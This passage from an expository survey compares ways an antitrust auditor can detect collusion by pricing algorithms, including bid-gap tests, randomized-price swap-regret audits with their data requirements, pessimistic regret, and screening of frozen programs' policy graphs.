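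The method assumes that winning a job doesn't affect a firm's later costs, so a firm that bids high because it is short of workers could fail the test. Chassang and colleagues say that failing doesn't necessarily mean collusion. But the Japanese competition authority investigated four groups of firms in their data, and in three the gap in the bids disappeared after the investigation began. The firms in the fourth group at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

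Firms can also learn to pass tests for collusion. When Kawai and Nakabayashi tracked bidders after an intervention, their test for bid rigging no longer rejected competition. They conclude that the firms kept colluding and hid the evidence.

### Using random prices as experiments

Hartline, Long and Zhang designed their audit for markets in which the auditor knows neither demand nor the rivals' prices. In each period $t$, the seller logs the probability $\pi^t(p)$ with which its program would charge each price $p$, the price $p^t$ that the program then drew, and the quantity $x^t(p^t)$ that it sold. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at any price $p$ as

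$$\tilde x^t(p)=\begin{cases}x^t(p)/\pi^t(p) & \text{if } p=p^t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The estimate is correct on average, though any single one can be far off. Suppose a seller charges some price with probability 10% and would sell 7 units at it. The estimate is 70 one time in ten and zero otherwise, which averages 7. The average is correct whatever the rivals charge, as long as their prices in that period don't depend on the outcome of the seller's draw.

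For a seller with unit cost $c$, the estimated gain from charging $p'$ whenever it would have charged $p$ is

$$\tilde R(p,p')=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi^t(p)\big[(p'-c)\,\tilde x^t(p')-(p-c)\,\tilde x^t(p)\big].$$

The auditor finds the best replacement for each price, which may be the price itself, and adds up the gains. The total is the seller's estimated swap regret.

Each period counts towards a price in proportion to how likely the seller was to charge that price. The estimate therefore reflects any connection between the seller's prices and its rivals'. Suppose firm 1 in the discount game charges High with probability 90% on odd days and 10% on even days. Firm 2 charges High on either exactly the odd days or exactly the even days.

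| | Firm 2 High on odd days | Firm 2 High on even days |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's High frequency | 50% | 50% |
| Firm 2's High frequency | 50% | 50% |
| Firm 1's gain from replacing High with Low | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Firm 1's gain from replacing Low with High | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Firm 1's swap regret | 0.8 | 0 |

The frequency test accepts both records. The regret audit distinguishes them using only firm 1's log, because firm 1's earnings on the rare occasions when it departed from its usual price depend on firm 2's price at the time.

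The example uses profits to keep the numbers simple. The actual audit uses sales so that the auditor can recalculate regret at every plausible cost and take the lowest figure. This is how sellers with high prices passed in the simulations with unknown costs. The audit also depends on the seller drawing its prices from the probabilities it logs. Hartline, Long and Zhang say the seller could prove this with modern cryptography.

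External regret would be too weak a standard even if no seller had private information about demand. Hartline, Wang and Zhang construct a market in which one seller manipulates another that uses a common type of learning program. Both charge more than the equilibrium price in a fixed share of periods and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet neither has any external regret in the long run.

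### How much data the audit needs

The auditor sets a target $r$ for regret, estimates the seller's regret, and adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is at most $2r$. The margin is large if the seller rarely tries even one of the prices, so a seller can't pass by leaving the auditor with too little data.

Let $k$ be the number of prices, $\bar p$ the highest price and $\underline\pi$ the smallest probability that the seller ever gives to any price. The proof by Hartline, Long and Zhang requires

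$$T\ \ge\ 8\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\Big)\Big(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\Big)^2\Big(\frac1{\underline\pi}+1\Big)^2$$

periods. (The theorem in the main text has a 2 in place of the 8, but the appendix uses the larger number.) With that much data, a seller whose regret is at most $r$ passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A seller whose regret is above $2r$ at every plausible cost fails with at least the same probability. There is no guarantee for sellers in between.

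In the three-price game, a firm at the midpoint price misses a gain of only 0.0059 per period, so $r$ must be about 0.0029 to detect this. If the firm charges every price at least 1% of the time and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of error, the formula gives 1.9 trillion periods, or 60,000 years at one price per second.

The formula requires so many periods because it must hold for any pattern of demand, including one designed to mislead the auditor. If demand and the rival's price are steady, about four million periods are enough to estimate the gain with a standard error of 0.0015. With a new price every minute, that still takes about eight years. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge that the bound is large and recommend the audit for online markets with frequent transactions.

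A seller whose program doesn't experiment can add experiments itself by charging a random price with probability $k\underline\pi$ in each period and otherwise letting the program choose. Hartline, Long and Zhang prove that if the highest price is 1, this adds at most $k\underline\pi$ to the seller's regret, provided that the program still works well when it skips random periods. In the three-price game, a competitive firm that charges each higher price 1% of the time loses about 0.6% of its profit. Halving the experiments would reduce this loss, but the audit would then need about four times as much data.

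### Prices the seller never tries

Some sellers don't want to try every price. A shop may prefer 2.99 to 3.00, avoid the number 13, or already know that some prices are bad. The original audit doesn't work for such a seller, because a price with probability zero produces no sales to learn from.

For untried prices, Hartline, Wang and Zhang use the worst case that fits the data. They assume only that a seller never sells more by raising its price, so sales at an untried price are at most what the seller would have sold at the next lower price it might have charged. If there is no such lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. The resulting *pessimistic regret* is the highest regret consistent with the seller's log.

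This adds very little to the regret calculated for the shop that avoids 3.00, because the auditor assumes at most one extra cent on each unit it could have sold at 2.99. It can add much more for a seller that tries only one price. Suppose both firms in the three-price game always charge the Nash price. Each sells to 47% of customers and has no regret. But nothing in either firm's log rules out selling just as much at the monopoly price, so each firm's pessimistic regret is 0.213 per period, almost as much as its profit of 0.223. To pass, a firm would have to charge each of the two higher prices with some probability in every period.

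Better statistics can't reveal what a seller would have earned at a price it never charged. Suppose a seller with no costs always charges 1 and sells half a unit per period. If nobody would pay 2, it has no regret. If all its customers would pay 2, it could earn 0.5 more per period by charging that. The log is the same in both cases, however long it gets, so the auditor must risk either clearing a seller that is missing a large gain or failing one that is missing nothing.

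Hartline, Wang and Zhang choose to risk overstating regret because they hold the seller responsible for showing that it competes. They prove that any method that reliably avoids understating regret must give an estimate at least as high as the pessimistic regret. With enough data, their own estimate is no higher than that, so no other method with this property can be more lenient.

The choice has legal consequences, because they want the audit to be a *per se* rule. Failing it would itself be a violation, and the authority wouldn't have to show that customers were harmed. They argue that sellers can easily obtain programs that optimise. A seller with such a program would still have to experiment enough to prove that it optimises.

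Sellers may also be unable or unwilling to disclose their probabilities. If these change very slowly, the auditor can estimate them from the seller's price frequencies over a short window. Even if no probability changes by more than one millionth per period, the guarantee for three prices and a million periods allows errors of about four percentage points.

Price frequencies are a poor substitute if the seller's prices follow a fixed pattern. Suppose the firms in the discount game strictly take turns discounting, so that neither has any swap regret. Firm 1 earns 4 whenever it charges High and 7 whenever it charges Low. An auditor who thinks the firm picks its price by tossing a coin each day will conclude that Low is the better price and estimate the firm's regret at 1.5. She would also estimate 1.5 if the firms always matched each other's prices, though firm 1's true regret would then be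 1. The guarantee doesn't cover firm 1 when the firms take turns, because its probabilities jump between 0 and 1 every day. Hartline, Wang and Zhang leave open how an auditor could confirm from the data that a seller's probabilities change slowly.

### One run of a program

Even a perfect estimate applies to only one run of the program. Suppose a seller tosses a coin before its first sale, then runs a colluding program if the coin lands heads and a competitive one if it lands tails. After tails, the regret measured from the log will be low, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang would let the seller pass even if the auditor knew about the coin.

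They prove that no method can reliably determine the regret of the seller's whole procedure from the log alone. That regret is an average over both outcomes of the coin flip that chose the program, and the log covers only the program that ran. This is true even if both programs try every price.

Ordinary learning programs can behave like the coin. Wu and Zeevi's sellers, for example, ended at different prices in different simulations. A pass therefore gives little assurance about what a program will do after a restart or in a different market. An auditor needs access to the program itself to find that out.

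### Asking the program what it would do

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose that an authority take frozen copies of the firms' programs and determine the price each would charge in every possible situation. If the programs use only last period's prices, each combination of those prices is one situation, or *state*. The authority draws an arrow from each state to the one that would follow it. Each state has exactly one outgoing arrow, so every path ends in a state that repeats or in a cycle of states.

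Harrington's scheme from the discount game is a small example. Each program charges High if both firms charged the same price last period, and Low otherwise. High-High and Low-Low therefore both lead to High-High. The two mixed states lead to Low-Low, where the firms punish each other for one period before returning to High. The path to High-High from each of the other three states therefore starts at or passes through Low-Low.

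If both programs instead always charge High, every state leads directly to High-High without a punishment first. Both pairs of programs charge High every day, so only the graphs show which pair would react to a price cut.

However, the graph for two programs that always charge Low has the same shape as the graph for two that always charge High. Eschenbaum and Meylahn use only the shape so that an authority doesn't need to know prices, demand or costs. Their measures can therefore detect a pattern of punishment and return, but not whether prices are high.

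To see which shapes go with collusion, they examined the 101 Nash equilibria that arise in the repeated three-price game when firms remember one period and their patience varies. The game then has nine states. The table gives averages for the equilibria that lead to each price.

| | Nash price | Midpoint | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of equilibria | 28 | 48 | 25 |
| Most paths through one state on the way | 1.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
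| States leading directly to the final outcome | 6.75 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Average steps to the final outcome | 0.85 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Across these equilibria, the collusion index has a correlation of 0.94 with the number of paths through the busiest state and −0.83 with the number of states leading directly to the final outcome.

Of the 28 equilibria in the first column, 27 have a collusive outcome that Eschenbaum and Meylahn miss because they measure only the largest piece of the graph. Suppose, for example, that both firms charge the monopoly price until one departs from it, and then charge the Nash price for ever. The graph splits into two pieces. The state in which both charged the monopoly price leads only to itself, and the other eight states lead to the Nash price. The larger piece looks just like competition. Measuring the piece with the highest price instead doesn't help, because no path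 leads back to that price through a punishment, and the correlation for the busiest state then falls almost to zero.

They next trained pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices, which gives 225 states. The 1,800 runs lasted a million periods each and covered discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The correlations with the collusion index were 0.67 for the busiest state and −0.67 for the states leading directly to the final outcome. The blind spot mattered little because these programs did not learn permanent punishment. It would matter more if a firm deliberately programmed such a punishment.

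A correlation of 0.67 means the measure accounts for about 45% of the variation in the index. The correlation is useful for deciding where to look but too weak for judging a single pair of programs. It was strongest where collusion was common. For the busiest state, it was 0.73 at a discount factor of 0.95 and only 0.06 at 0.1, where the programs hardly ever colluded.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn also paired programs that had trained separately. The average collusion index fell from 0.65 to 0.14, yet on average 89 of a possible 224 paths still passed through the busiest state. Among these pairs, the number of paths through that state had almost no relation to the index. The programs had kept their old responses, even though those responses no longer produced high prices.

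A busy state is also weak evidence that price cuts are unprofitable. The programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied reacted to price cuts, but one firm nearly always still had a more profitable strategy. An authority that knows the payoffs can check, as they did, whether any strategy against a frozen program earns more than going along with the high price. This would identify the permanent punishments that the graph's shape does not reveal, and high prices that no threat supports.

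Asking about every state becomes impractical as the number of states grows. With $n$ firms, $m$ prices and a memory of $l$ periods, there are $m^{nl}$ states. Two firms with 15 prices have 225 states if they remember one period and 50,625 if they remember two. Ten firms with ten prices have ten billion even if they remember only one period. The authority could sample the states, but it might miss those where punishment occurs. Eschenbaum and Meylahn expect real programs to use a more compact summary of the past, which would reduce the number of questions.

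Hartline, Long and Zhang doubt that a program can be tested reliably outside its market. A program may take in far more kinds of data than anyone can test, and its designer may hide the collusive responses, much as Volkswagen made its cars behave differently during emissions tests. Eschenbaum and Meylahn agree that the authority would have to verify that the program it queries is the one in use. They call their method a screen, not a finding of collusion. They offer no cutoff that works in every market and note that a busy state may reflect an ordinary business constraint.

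The regret audit needs a seller that randomises, while the graph needs a program that has stopped learning and always charges the same price in the same state. A program that usually charges its preferred price and occasionally tries another could provide evidence for both, because its experiments would reveal its regret and its preferred prices would form the graph.

### The records compared

Moving from price frequencies to fuller records changes both what an auditor can reject and what she has to know beforehand.

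| Records | What the auditor must know | What she can reject | What she cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate price frequencies | Every firm's profit at every combination of prices | Frequencies that fit no correlated equilibrium | Which prices coincided and, often, which firm missed a gain |
| Joint frequencies | The same profits | Any record with swap regret, including which firm missed a gain and at which price | Whether the firm feared retaliation or made a mistake |
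| All bids in each auction | The auction's rules and, for cuts in bids, a minimum markup | The claim that more than a certain share of bids was competitive | Whether the other bids were collusive |
| One seller's sales and price distributions | A range for the seller's cost | High swap regret by that seller, without any data from its rivals | The seller's true cost, its sales at untried prices, and what another run would do |
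| Answers to policy queries | The possible states, and that the program is the one in use | Nothing from the graph's shape alone, which only flags punishment followed by a return | Whether prices are high, whether price cuts would pay, and whether a permanent punishment exists |
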